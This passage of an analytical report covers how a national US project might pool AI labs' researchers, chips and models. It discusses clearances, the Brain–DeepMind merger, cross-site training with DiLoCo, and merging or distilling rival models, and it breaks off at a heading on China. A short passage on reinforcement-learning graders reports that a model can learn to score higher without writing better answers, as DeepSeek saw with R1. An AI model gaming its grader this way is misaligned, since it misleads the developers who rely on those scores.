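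In early October, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in *The Atlantic* that labs should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). The same week, OpenAI fired three researchers, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. The researchers dispute their dismissals and warn of a "chilling" effect on colleagues (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

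Eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave New York Magazine several reasons for leaving, according to a summary by the Chinese news site Huxiu. These included fear of losing control of the technology, opposition to military work, and a belief that research on unemployment would go better outside the companies. A government could address one of these objections and still lose people over another.

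Curi's sources think a few top researchers now have so much influence that any deal with the Trump administration would need their approval, but the record is more mixed. Researchers complicated Anthropic's attempts to settle with the Pentagon and helped persuade OpenAI to support more regulation. But in late November, OpenAI and Anthropic were still training more powerful models, even though some employees at both companies said all new training should stop (Wright, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*). Most dissenters in 2026 signed a petition and stayed, unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, nearly all of whom threatened to leave over a single demand.

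### Who could get a security clearance

Some researchers who wanted to join might not be allowed to. If the government classified the project, staff would need security clearances. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out background checks for the Pentagon and its contractors, and under the rules in its *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, non-citizens, including permanent residents, do not qualify for clearances. Foreign-born researchers who have become American citizens can apply like anyone else.

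Officials can give a non-citizen a Limited Access Authorization for a specific project. The person must have a rare skill that the project urgently needs and that no available citizen who has or could get a clearance can supply. A Defense Department checklist on STIG Viewer (2025) limits the authorization to Secret and below, and rules out interim access while the application is pending.

This could exclude a large part of a frontier team. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38 percent of the top AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, compared with 37 percent in the United States. A degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and some of those researchers have since become American citizens. But the loss would still be serious for a lab if its best people on one part of a training run held foreign passports.

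Citizens also have to wait. ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with clearances, gives these average times for new applicants from defense contractors:

| Clearance | Starting the case | Investigation | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 days | 59 days | 117 days | 197 days |
| Top Secret | 20 days | 97 days | 126 days | 243 days |

A Top Secret clearance takes eight months in total, more than half of which is spent waiting for a decision after the investigation. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* gives a lower government-wide figure of 205 days and explains that officials publish several measures covering different parts of the process. Officials could probably process a high-priority project's applications first. They can also grant citizens interim access, so part of the team could start much sooner.

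The citizenship rule comes from an executive order, according to ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens*, so a president could change it without Congress. The atomic bomb project offers precedents for and against admitting non-citizens. Enrico Fermi was legally an enemy alien for part of the time he was building the first nuclear reactor. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the project with the British team, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

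The government could also leave most of the training unclassified and require clearances only for military applications. That would keep the foreign researchers and avoid the eight-month wait. It would not satisfy people who want a single project mainly to stop Chinese spying.

### Google merges Brain and DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London lab, in 2014 and let it run largely separately from Google Brain, its own research group in California. On April 20, 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced that it was merging the two labs. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as an effort to keep Google from falling behind.

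Google settled the leadership first. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, took charge of the new Google DeepMind. Dean, Brain's co-founder and best-known leader, became chief scientist of both Google DeepMind and Google Research but reported directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to The Next Web. He therefore did not have to work under Hassabis, his former counterpart. Another senior Brain researcher, Zoubin Ghahramani, joined DeepMind's research leadership.

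On the day of the announcement, Hassabis said in a message to staff that the members of a new scientific board would be chosen in the coming days (Google DeepMind, 2023). He added that managers were still working out what the change would mean for individual teams.

Combining the teams' code and compute took less work. JAX, a framework for training models, came from Google, and DeepMind already used it widely. ETCentric's *Google Restructures AI Research Units into Google DeepMind* (2023) lists JAX among the two groups' combined achievements. Both groups also used chips that Google owned, so Google did not have to move any hardware or renegotiate a lease. It did have to decide how to divide the chips between the new joint model and other research, and Pichai could settle any argument.

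Publication was more sensitive. Brain researchers had published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, and competitors had built products on it. The *Washington Post* later reported that in February 2023 Dean told staff Google would hold back papers until it had turned the work into products. Scientists who had joined either lab partly for the freedom to publish now had less of it. Scientists at merging rival firms would also need rules about what each team could tell the other, at least until the deal was complete.

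There was friction before the merger too. DeepMind had sought more independence from Google for years and had failed to get it in 2021. Putting Hassabis in charge of the combined lab probably made the loss easier to accept. But three years after the merger, DeepMind employees were still arguing that Google's military work betrayed DeepMind's values, and the British staff had voted to unionize over it.

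Google announced Gemini, the merged lab's first major model, on December 6, 2023, about seven and a half months after the merger. The largest version, Gemini Ultra, became available to the public in February 2024.

Most of those months went into training and testing, which any lab would have had to do, so they don't measure how long the merger delayed Gemini. OpenAI spent about seven months between finishing GPT-4's training and releasing it. Pichai said on May 10, less than three weeks after the merger was announced, that Gemini was already in training. Hassabis wrote in his message that senior managers had been coordinating the two labs' efforts "over recent months", so the joint work began before the official date. Google also released another large model, PaLM 2, in May, while the merger was under way.

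Two rival companies would need longer to reach the same point. They would have to agree on a price, satisfy regulators and lenders, and choose between software stacks that may not run on each other's chips. If they disagreed about who should lead, nobody would have authority over both companies to decide, as Pichai did over Google's two labs. OpenAI and Anthropic would be an especially difficult pair. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was neglecting safety, and in 2026 Amodei called some of Altman's public statements "straight up lies".

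Seven and a half months is therefore a reasonable lower bound on the time a full merger of rivals would take from announcement to a new joint model, at least under peacetime management. A government in a crisis could move faster by accepting a less polished model, since it would not need to prepare a product for millions of customers. It could also adopt one lab's management and software from the first day and add people from the other labs gradually. That would avoid much of the work of combining organizations, but researchers from the other labs would have to work under a competitor's managers, and those who refused could resign.

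## Training one model on different chips at distant sites

Google's two labs started Gemini quickly in 2023 partly because they shared a framework, JAX, and a make of chip. Most rivals have less in common. Google trains on its own TPUs, while OpenAI and Meta rely mostly on Nvidia's chips. Anthropic uses both, along with Amazon's Trainium chips. Their data centres may also be thousands of kilometres apart. To train one model together, these companies would have to get it running on each make of chip and find a way to synchronise training across distant sites.

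### Software for each make of chip

Anthropic already does some of this within one company. It serves Claude on all three makes of chip and aims to give users equally good answers on each, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025). Each make has its own software stack, so Anthropic's engineers have to adapt and test the model for each one.

The top layer of the stack is the framework, in which researchers write the model as a series of mathematical operations. PyTorch, which began at Meta, is the most widely used, and JAX is its main competitor. A lab that changes framework has to rewrite the model and the code that feeds it data and saves its progress. Using a new chip with the same framework still requires an adapter. *H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, warns that the same PyTorch command can behave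 differently under different chip makers' adapters.

The compiler sits below the framework and translates the operations into instructions for the chip. The chip maker usually supplies it. A lab's engineers rewrite the model's code in patterns that the compiler handles efficiently, and choose settings such as the precision of the arithmetic.

The communication library moves numbers between chips. A framework can use Nvidia's library on an Nvidia cluster or AMD's on an AMD cluster, but *HetCCL* (2026) explains that the libraries are incompatible, so the framework cannot run across a mixed cluster. The servers generally connect over the same kind of network, so engineers can solve this with new code, without rewiring the buildings.

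The lowest software layer consists of routines for heavy operations such as multiplying matrices. Engineers write fast routines around a chip's memory and circuits, so they have to rewrite or retune them for a different chip. They also have to divide up the model differently. Tang and colleagues trained the same 100-billion-parameter model on 256 chips of each of four types. They split the model's layers into 8 groups for one type and 32 for another.

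Even after all this work, the same model can behave differently on different hardware. Three faults made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. One, unrelated to the type of chip, sent requests to the wrong servers. The other two affected only TPUs. The first TPU fault was a faulty setting that occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or make obvious syntax errors in code.

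The other TPU fault began in the compiler. Claude calculates the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. As a result, two steps that should have agreed on the most probable token sometimes disagreed, and that token was dropped. Anthropic put in a workaround in December 2024. The following August, its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a second bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. This bug appeared only with certain models and batch sizes, and it could come and go depending on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on.

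All of this happened while Claude was answering users, so engineers could return to the old code. In a training run, errors on one make of chip would feed into the weights used by every other chip. If nobody noticed for a week, the project might have to go back to a saved copy and lose that week's work. Tang and colleagues tested for smaller discrepancies by training a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each of their four chips and on an Nvidia A100. The average difference in training loss, a measure of the model's error, ranged from 0.4 to 1.2 percent. That was within their limit of 1.5 percent, but a frontier run can have hundreds of thousands of steps.

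### How long a port takes

Companies seldom publish how long they need to move a model to another make of chip. The closest recent example is Olmo 3 7B, which the Allen Institute for AI trained with PyTorch on GPUs. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes a second training run, from scratch on TPUs with Google's software, that matched the original. The institute released Olmo 3 in November 2025 and Google published the result in September 2026, so the port and the training together probably took less than ten months.

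That is a loose upper limit, and the conditions were unusually good. Google's engineers know TPUs well, and the institute had published the model's data, code, settings and training logs. A rival lab would share such material only as part of a pooling agreement. The model was also small, and for a frontier model, engineers would have to repeat much of the tuning on thousands of chips.

The tools for running large jobs need porting too. In July 2026 PyTorch published an account by AMD and Meta engineers of porting Monarch, a system for controlling distributed training, to AMD's GPUs. Chinese engineers have tried to do more of this work once for everybody. Tang and colleagues built a common layer with over 300 standard operations, which lets a researcher run a PyTorch program on any supported chip by adding one line. Engineers still have to make each operation fast and accurate on every chip.

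AI coding agents have probably shortened this work. They write most of the code at Anthropic, and they can automatically check a new routine's results against the old one's. But there are no public before-and-after figures, and the compiler bug suggests that the time saved may be limited. Anthropic's usual tests missed the bug, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An agent might write a routine in an afternoon, but engineers would still need time on a large cluster to find errors that appear only there. A reasonable guess is that the work would take a few weeks at a lab that already uses both makes of chip and several months at one that does not.

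### Dividing a training step

A model learns in steps. In each step, it makes predictions about a batch of text, and the chips calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the error. The results, one number per weight, are called gradients. The chips use them to adjust the weights slightly before the next step.

No single chip could hold a frontier model or train it in time, so engineers divide each training step among many chips, usually in several ways at once. Tensor parallelism divides individual matrix calculations among chips, which have to exchange partial results within every layer of the model. This takes so much communication that the chips normally sit in the same server. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips some of the layers, and each group passes its results to the next. Data parallelism gives each group a full copy of the model and a different part of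 the batch. Each group computes different gradients, so the groups keep their copies identical by averaging the gradients before adjusting the weights.

The exchange also means that a fast chip can lose time waiting for a slow one. Suppose a joint run has 60,000 fast chips and 40,000 that work at half the speed. If every chip gets the same amount of work, the fast ones finish early and wait, so all 100,000 together produce only as much as 50,000 fast chips would. The project would do better to use the 60,000 fast chips alone. If each fast chip instead gets twice as much work as each slow one, they all finish together, and the output equals that of 60,000 + 40,000 ÷ 2 = 80,000 fast chips.

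To divide the work this way, engineers need to know how fast each chip is in practice, which can differ from what its specifications suggest. One of the four types in the Shanghai study had at least 1.5 times the rated speed of another, but trained the 100-billion-parameter model 31 percent more slowly because it had less memory. Counting chips in H100-equivalents would not capture that difference.

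### China's experiments with mixed chips

The Shanghai experiments are the best public test of a mixed cluster. Tang and colleagues do not name the four types of chip used, but some are probably Chinese designs. Each type handled its own layers of the model in a pipeline, so different types only had to exchange results where one group of layers met the next. The early layers need more memory, so they went to the chips with the most. A search program then worked out how many layers to give each type.

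On 1,024 chips, 256 of each of four types, the mixed cluster ran at 104 percent of the combined speed of the four separate clusters. Mixing can raise the total because each chip does the work that suits it. But the mixed cluster reached 104 percent partly because its batch was four times as large as each separate cluster's. At the same batch size, it reached only 77 percent. A project can't keep enlarging the batch to avoid this loss, because beyond a certain size the model learns very little from the extra text in each step.

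In a test with two types of chip, dividing the layers evenly made each training step take 26 percent longer than it did with the division the search program chose. The largest test combined 2,432 chips.

The test was still far smaller than a frontier run. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the 1,024 chips did roughly 7 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second. About 170 H100s could do the same at 40 percent of their peak speed. The study shows that engineers can get four incompatible stacks to work efficiently on one model, but it measured speed and did not produce a finished frontier model. A larger cluster would also have more failures, and in a pipeline a failure at one stage can hold up all the others.

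China has more reason than the United States to make this kind of training work, because its chip stock is smaller and split among Nvidia, Huawei and several other makers. An American project could leave out the less common chips and still have a very large cluster of one make.

### How much data the sites must send

With data parallelism across sites, each site has to send its gradients at every step. *Universal scaling law* (2026) reports that Microsoft has trained a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, MAI-Base-2, so 2 trillion is a realistic size. At 2 bytes per parameter, the gradients of a 2-trillion-parameter model come to 4 terabytes, or 32 terabits. A link that carries 10 terabits per second needs about 3 seconds to send them, and one that carries 100 gigabits per second needs more than 5 minutes.

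If each step's calculations take 5 seconds and the chips wait during the transfer, the chips are busy 61 percent of the time with the 10-terabit link and less than 2 percent with the 100-gigabit link. To limit the delay to a twentieth of the calculation time, the sites would need about 130 terabits per second.

Distance adds little delay, because light travels 1,000 kilometres through fibre in about 5 milliseconds. The capacity of the link between sites therefore matters far more than its length.

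High-capacity links between sites are expensive but cost far less than the data centres they connect. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyses a design in which 23 sites, connected by 4,800 kilometres of new fibre, train a model with 72 trillion parameters. Each site would get a share of the batch in proportion to its computing capacity. The links would have to carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run.

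Time would probably be a bigger problem than money for a pooling project. Fibre that crosses state lines needs permits, and each company has been connecting its own campuses, with little reason to build large private links to its rivals'. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis put Microsoft's fibre contracts at more than $10 billion, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Two firms with sites near a major fibre route could connect much sooner than firms that had to build a new one.

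Google has the longest public record of training across sites. It trained its first Gemini Ultra model on TPUs in several data centres, according to its technical report, quoted in *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*. Google used data parallelism across large groups of chips, and its network was fast enough to synchronize the sites in the ordinary way. It has not said how many sites it used or how far apart they were. It later used the same method to divide the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* described how Google could go further by linking its clusters in Ohio with those in Iowa and Nebraska.

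Nvidia tested a much longer link in 2025, when it trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. The result suggests that companies with the same make of chip could synchronize a joint run in the usual way if they had enough fibre. But only one company took part in the test, and a frontier run would use far more chips for several months.

### Synchronizing less often

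If the sites do not have enough fibre, they can exchange results less often. Google DeepMind researchers introduced the best-known method, DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training), in 2023. It works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and gets its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains alone for a set number of steps, perhaps 100.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old shared ones and sends the difference.
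4. The system averages these differences and uses the result to update the shared weights. It also takes account of the direction of earlier updates, which works better than simply averaging the sites' weights.
5. Every site receives the new shared weights and starts again.

For *M* sites, the average difference is Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ(θ_old − θ_m), where θ_old is the old shared weights and θ_m is site *m*'s weights after training alone. Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and falls to 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at another. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, so the average is 0.08. Plain averaging would set the new weight to 0.92, but if earlier updates had also lowered it, DiLoCo might lower it a little more.

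If the sites exchange results over the 100-gigabit link every 100 steps, they train for 500 seconds and then spend 320 seconds sending data, so the chips are busy 61 percent of the time instead of under 2 percent. If they also shorten each number from 16 bits to 4, the transfer takes 80 seconds and the chips are busy 86 percent of the time.

A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, avoids most of the remaining delay by dividing the model into fragments and sending one at a time while the chips continue training. The sites must still keep pace with one another, so one slow or broken site can hold up the rest.

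Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Each site sends its fragments to a central program, which updates the shared model once it has received them from a minimum number of sites, which can be as low as one. If there is time to spare, the program waits briefly for more sites. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. A site that drops out can rejoin by copying the current state from another site.

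A national project would have so many chips that failures would be constant. If each of 1.2 million chips failed once a year, one would fail about every 26 seconds. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated training with that many chips and that failure rate. They found that a conventional system able to drop failed chips spent 58 percent of its time on useful training, compared with 88 percent for Decoupled DiLoCo with the chips in eight separate groups.

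The researchers also tested adding groups of chips partway through a run and removing them again. A 2-billion-parameter model started with four groups and at times had sixteen. The extra chips cut training time by 38 percent with the new method, but by only 20 percent with conventional training. A company could therefore lend chips overnight, when it has fewer customers to serve, and take them back in the morning.

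### How large these runs have been

The largest documented runs with these methods are small by frontier standards:

| Run | Model size | Hardware | Connection | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 112 H100s | Internet | 82% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants, each with at least 8 Nvidia B200s | Internet | 94.5% |
| Google's four-region run (2026) | 12 billion | TPUs in four US regions | 2–5 gigabits per second | not published |

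Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, achieved the high figure for their model by compressing the updates by a factor of more than 146. Each participant sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 values, at 2 bits each, and saved what it left out for later rounds. The method, SparseLoCo, comes from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). Participants computed for 20 minutes at a time, then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates over ordinary internet connections.

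The finished model did about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in the normal way on nearly twice as much text. It scored higher than LLaMA on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (67.1 percent to 65.6), and lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6 percent to 84.3). But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and the two models' training data differed, so the comparison is only a rough check on the method.

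The Google run matters more for pooling because it used real data centres far apart. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the run finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronization over the same links. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training. In separate tests on Google's Gemma 4 models, average accuracy was 64.1 percent with Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4 percent without it.

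Estimates of the drop in quality vary. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates from earlier DiLoCo results that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the compute. If each doubling of the number of sites lost the same share, two sites would lose about an eighth, and the 500,000 research chips of Alder and Birch, the two hypothetical companies, would do the work of about 437,000. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found no clear drop in quality with eight groups on models of up to 9 billion parameters. *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that FlexDeMo, a related method, also came close to the loss achieved with full synchronization and was substantially faster. The drop in quality is therefore probably small for a few large sites, but nobody has published a test of these methods at frontier size.

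Most early studies compared only how well models predicted text. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) noted that researchers had done little work on how models performed after fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant. Lidin and colleagues did fine-tune their model, using conventional hardware. It then followed instructions better than a similar model trained in one place, but scored lower on school mathematics problems, at 64 percent compared with 79.

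Sites could also send less data, although the evidence comes from much smaller models. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated a 1,000-kilometre fibre link and found that, for a model with only 22,000 parameters, sending 5 bits per value instead of 16 tripled the rate of updates with almost no loss of quality. In a 70-million-parameter model, an error rate of one per million bits ruined the run when it affected the numbers that set the scale of the others. Engineers would have to protect those numbers from errors even if they compressed everything else.

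Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run in 2025. The gap exists partly because small groups training over the internet cannot afford as many chips as a frontier lab. A national project would have plenty of chips, but its engineers would be using the method at a thousand times the proven scale and might find problems that no small run had revealed.

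### Combining both problems

Decoupled DiLoCo could also help with mixed chips. If each company formed its own group, it could keep its own compiler, communication library and chip-level routines, and exchange only weights with the others. The companies would still have to agree on the model's design and on how to number and store its weights.

Google has tried training one model on different chips only with two generations of its own TPUs. The slowest groups of chips were 18 percent slower than the fastest, and Douillard, Rush and colleagues added another 10 percent of random variation. When the central program waited for all eight groups, the chips did useful work 84 percent of the time. When it waited for only one, the chips were never idle, but the model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7 percent. Waiting slightly longer for other groups raised the score to 37.0 percent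 and still kept the chips fully busy.

A joint run between Google and OpenAI would be a harder test. The chips would come from different makers, their speeds might differ by more than 18 percent, and small differences in arithmetic could build up during the long periods between exchanges. The idea looks sound, but a project should try it on a medium-sized model before committing a country's chips to it.

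The arrangement with the best record so far at frontier scale is one company training on one make of chip at several sites connected by fast private links. An American project that needed to move quickly would probably start with the large Nvidia clusters at a few companies and connect as many as the available fibre allowed. It could use DiLoCo for more distant sites if early tests went well. TPUs and Trainium chips would then be free for the large amount of other work.

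### Reinforcement learning

Much of that work would be reinforcement learning, which improves a model after it has learned from text. The model attempts many problems, a program scores its answers, and the training system adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. Generating the attempts uses much of the compute, and thousands of machines can do it with little communication between them.

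The machines generating attempts don't need the latest weights. In asynchronous training, according to Epoch AI, they often use a version two to five steps old, so they can keep working while a new one arrives. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, used attempts from more than 800 computers, which together supplied four times as much compute as the machines doing the training.

The data going back is small too. A million attempts of 10,000 tokens each would be about 40 gigabytes, which a 100-gigabit link could send in just over three seconds. Sending the new weights of a 2-trillion-parameter model to a site would take more than five minutes, but it could happen in the background.

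Generating attempts for reinforcement learning is nearly the same job as answering customers, which Anthropic already does on three makes of chip. One lab could therefore train the model on its own cluster while its rivals' chips generated the attempts, without anyone having to build a mixed cluster or a new fibre network. The lab would need a version of the model for each make of chip, but running a model is simpler than training it. Pooling chips this way could probably begin within weeks if the model already ran on them, and the benefit grows as labs spend more of their compute on reinforcement learning.

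A fault like the one that put Thai characters into English answers would be more serious here, because the faulty answers would become training data. The scoring program would reject many of these answers but might miss subtler errors. Each site would also need a full copy of the newest weights, which carries the same security risk as other shared access.

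## Combining the weights of rival models

DiLoCo can average weights from different sites because every site starts each round with the same model. Rival labs' finished models have no common starting point, so a national project that held the weights of Claude, GPT and Gemini could not merge them into one better model. It could benefit from the weights only by running the models or training them further.

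### Why averaging fails

The most obvious obstacle to averaging the weights of rival models is that the models differ in size. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to its download page (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*). Alibaba's Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). About 400 billion of Kimi's weights would therefore have no counterpart in Qwen, and there is no obvious way to pair up the rest.

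Each model also has its own vocabulary, a numbered list of the tokens it can read and write. DeepSeek's V3 has roughly 130,000 entries, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 has about 150,000. Entry 5,000 might be part of a French word in one list and a programming symbol in the other, so averaging the two models' weights for that entry would be meaningless.

Two models with the same design and vocabulary would still differ in their internal arrangement. A neural network consists of layers of units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and passes on a result. Training usually starts from random numbers, so which unit ends up doing which job depends on chance.

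Two tiny networks show the problem. Both compute the absolute value of a number, which is the number without any minus sign. Each network has two units and adds their outputs. A unit multiplies the input by its weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

| | First unit's weight | Second unit's weight | Output for 5 | Output for −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | −1 | 5 + 0 = 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
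| Network B | −1 | 1 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| Average of A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Networks A and B give the same answer for every number, but a network built by averaging their weights always outputs zero. If an engineer swaps B's units before averaging, B's answers stay the same and its weights match A's, so the averaged network gives the same answers too.

The same is true of larger networks. Suppose a layer multiplies its input *x* by weights *W* and applies a simple function σ to each unit, and the next layer multiplies the result by *V*. For any reordering *P* of the units, *V Pᵀ* σ(*P W x*) = *V* σ(*W x*), so the rearranged network gives exactly the same output.

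Finding the right order is harder when there are many units. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, calculate that a network with three layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent arrangements. Their algorithms avoid trying every arrangement by pairing units that have similar weights or respond similarly to the same data. The fastest takes seconds to a few minutes.

After this matching, Ainsworth and colleagues could average two separately trained image classifiers without any rise in error on a set of small photographs. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, matching greatly reduced the rise in error but did not eliminate it. They also merged models that had learned from different data, which is closer to what a national project would involve. The merged model had a lower loss than either original but was no more accurate.

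Those classifiers shared a design and were tiny compared with frontier models. Matching the order of units may not be enough for larger models, because matched units can still produce values on different scales. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an averaged network may then produce internal values unlike those the original networks learned to handle. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) tests matching both scale and order, but again on small image tasks.

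### Models with a common ancestor

Averaging works much better when two models are fine-tuned versions of the same original. Their units mostly keep the functions they had in the original, so engineers don't have to match them before averaging. They can subtract the original's weights from each version's, average the differences and add the result to the original's weights.

*Model Merging* (2026) identifies interference between skills as the main difficulty. If training on code raises a weight by 0.02 and training on medicine lowers it by 0.02, averaging the two models returns the weight to its original value, and both skills may suffer.

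A national project could deliberately create a common ancestor by giving every lab a copy of the country's best model. Each lab could train its copy on a different skill for a month, and the project could then average the copies. The labs' clusters would need to communicate very little during that month. But the project would have to choose one lab's model at the start, and the other labs' existing weights would contribute nothing to the average.

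### Distilling R1 into Qwen

Distillation avoids the matching problem because one model (the student) is trained on text that another (the teacher) generates. The two models can have completely different designs and vocabularies.

DeepSeek's release of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 is a well-documented case involving rival firms. DeepSeek's researchers had trained R1 by reinforcement learning on top of V3, their own 671-billion-parameter model. They then used its answers to improve several much smaller models from Alibaba and Meta, as they describe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025):

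1. They had a partly trained version of R1 attempt many problems and kept the good answers, which gave them about 600,000 reasoning samples.
2. They added about 200,000 samples of other work, such as writing and factual questions, drawing partly on V3's training data.
3. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama models on all 800,000 samples. The six students had between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters.

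The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on its first attempt. AIME is a difficult mathematics contest for American school students, MATH-500 is an easier set of mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. QwQ-32B-Preview was Alibaba's own reasoning model, and its scores come from DeepSeek's download page for R1.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
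|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 16.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 44.0 | 90.6 | 41.9 |

DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen beat Alibaba's own model of the same size by nearly 29 points on AIME. DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the resulting model did worse than the distilled version.

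The fine-tuning probably took little compute. If the samples averaged 10,000 tokens, the set contained 8 billion tokens, about 0.05 percent as much text as DeepSeek used to train V3. Training the 32-billion-parameter model on the set once would take 1,000 H100s a little over an hour. Generating and checking the samples probably took longer.

DeepSeek needed Qwen's weights to train Qwen on R1's answers, and Alibaba had already published them. Alibaba would have needed only R1's answers to do the same training itself. With the teacher's weights, engineers can also see the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. They can train the student to reduce Σ *p* × ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the teacher's probability for a token and *q* is the student's. This teaches the student which other tokens would have been nearly as good, but it is awkward when the two models have different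 vocabularies.

Distillation is a good way to bring a weaker lab's model close to the best one, but a national project would mainly want to improve the best one. The students in the table all scored below their teacher. The leading model could still learn from a rival that was better at a particular task.

Nobody knows how much distillation already happens between rivals. A revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek's researchers say they did not add any deliberately. American companies often attribute the strength of Chinese models to distillation. Jernite, Chen and colleagues doubt this in *China's AI Policies*, because the companies' own figures show little access by the Chinese developers they accuse.

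A lab with a rival's weights can also continue training the model. Moonshot's latest release suggests what that might achieve. The company published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 and announced K3.1 Pro on October 24, after a large round of further reinforcement learning and some design changes. On Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions, the model's estimated advantage over the average rose from 0.9 to 5.1 percentage points, according to the Chinese news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). Any Chinese firm with enough chips could have started similar work from the same weights in July.

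### Grading, routing and research help

A rival's model can also grade answers during reinforcement learning. Programs can check mathematics and code but are little use for judging essays, so labs often train a model to grade them. The model being graded may then learn to score higher without writing better answers. DeepSeek's researchers saw this with R1 and used their preference-based grader only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

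Graders from several labs would be harder to fool than a grader from one. If two graders each accepted 10 percent of bad answers, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only 1 percent. In practice the gain would be smaller, because leading models learn from many of the same web pages and probably make some of the same mistakes.

Sending each task to the strongest model is the quickest way to use several models, since it involves no training. It could help because models have different strengths. In Alibaba's launch charts, Qwen4-Max beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by 75.7 to 74.2 on DeepSWE, a coding test, but trailed Kimi K3.1 by 48.5 to 67.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a computer's command line.

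Choosing the strongest model is harder than those scores suggest. In the same charts, Opus 5.5 scores nearly eight points below Kimi on Terminal-Bench, while in 问舟's report Opus is slightly ahead, at 66.4 to 65.7. A project would need to test the models itself, on its own tasks. Even then, routing would improve the country's use of AI but would not produce a stronger model.

The project could also give every research team the country's best model as an assistant. This may be worth more than the other labs' weights, given how much of Anthropic's code Claude already writes. Researchers at a lab with a weaker model would gain the most, especially if they could use the leading lab's unreleased models.

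Labs can use each other's models for grading, routing and research help without sharing the weights. American labs could therefore get much of the benefit through shared access if they dropped their rules against using outputs to build competing models and set aside enough chips to serve one another.

### China's open weights

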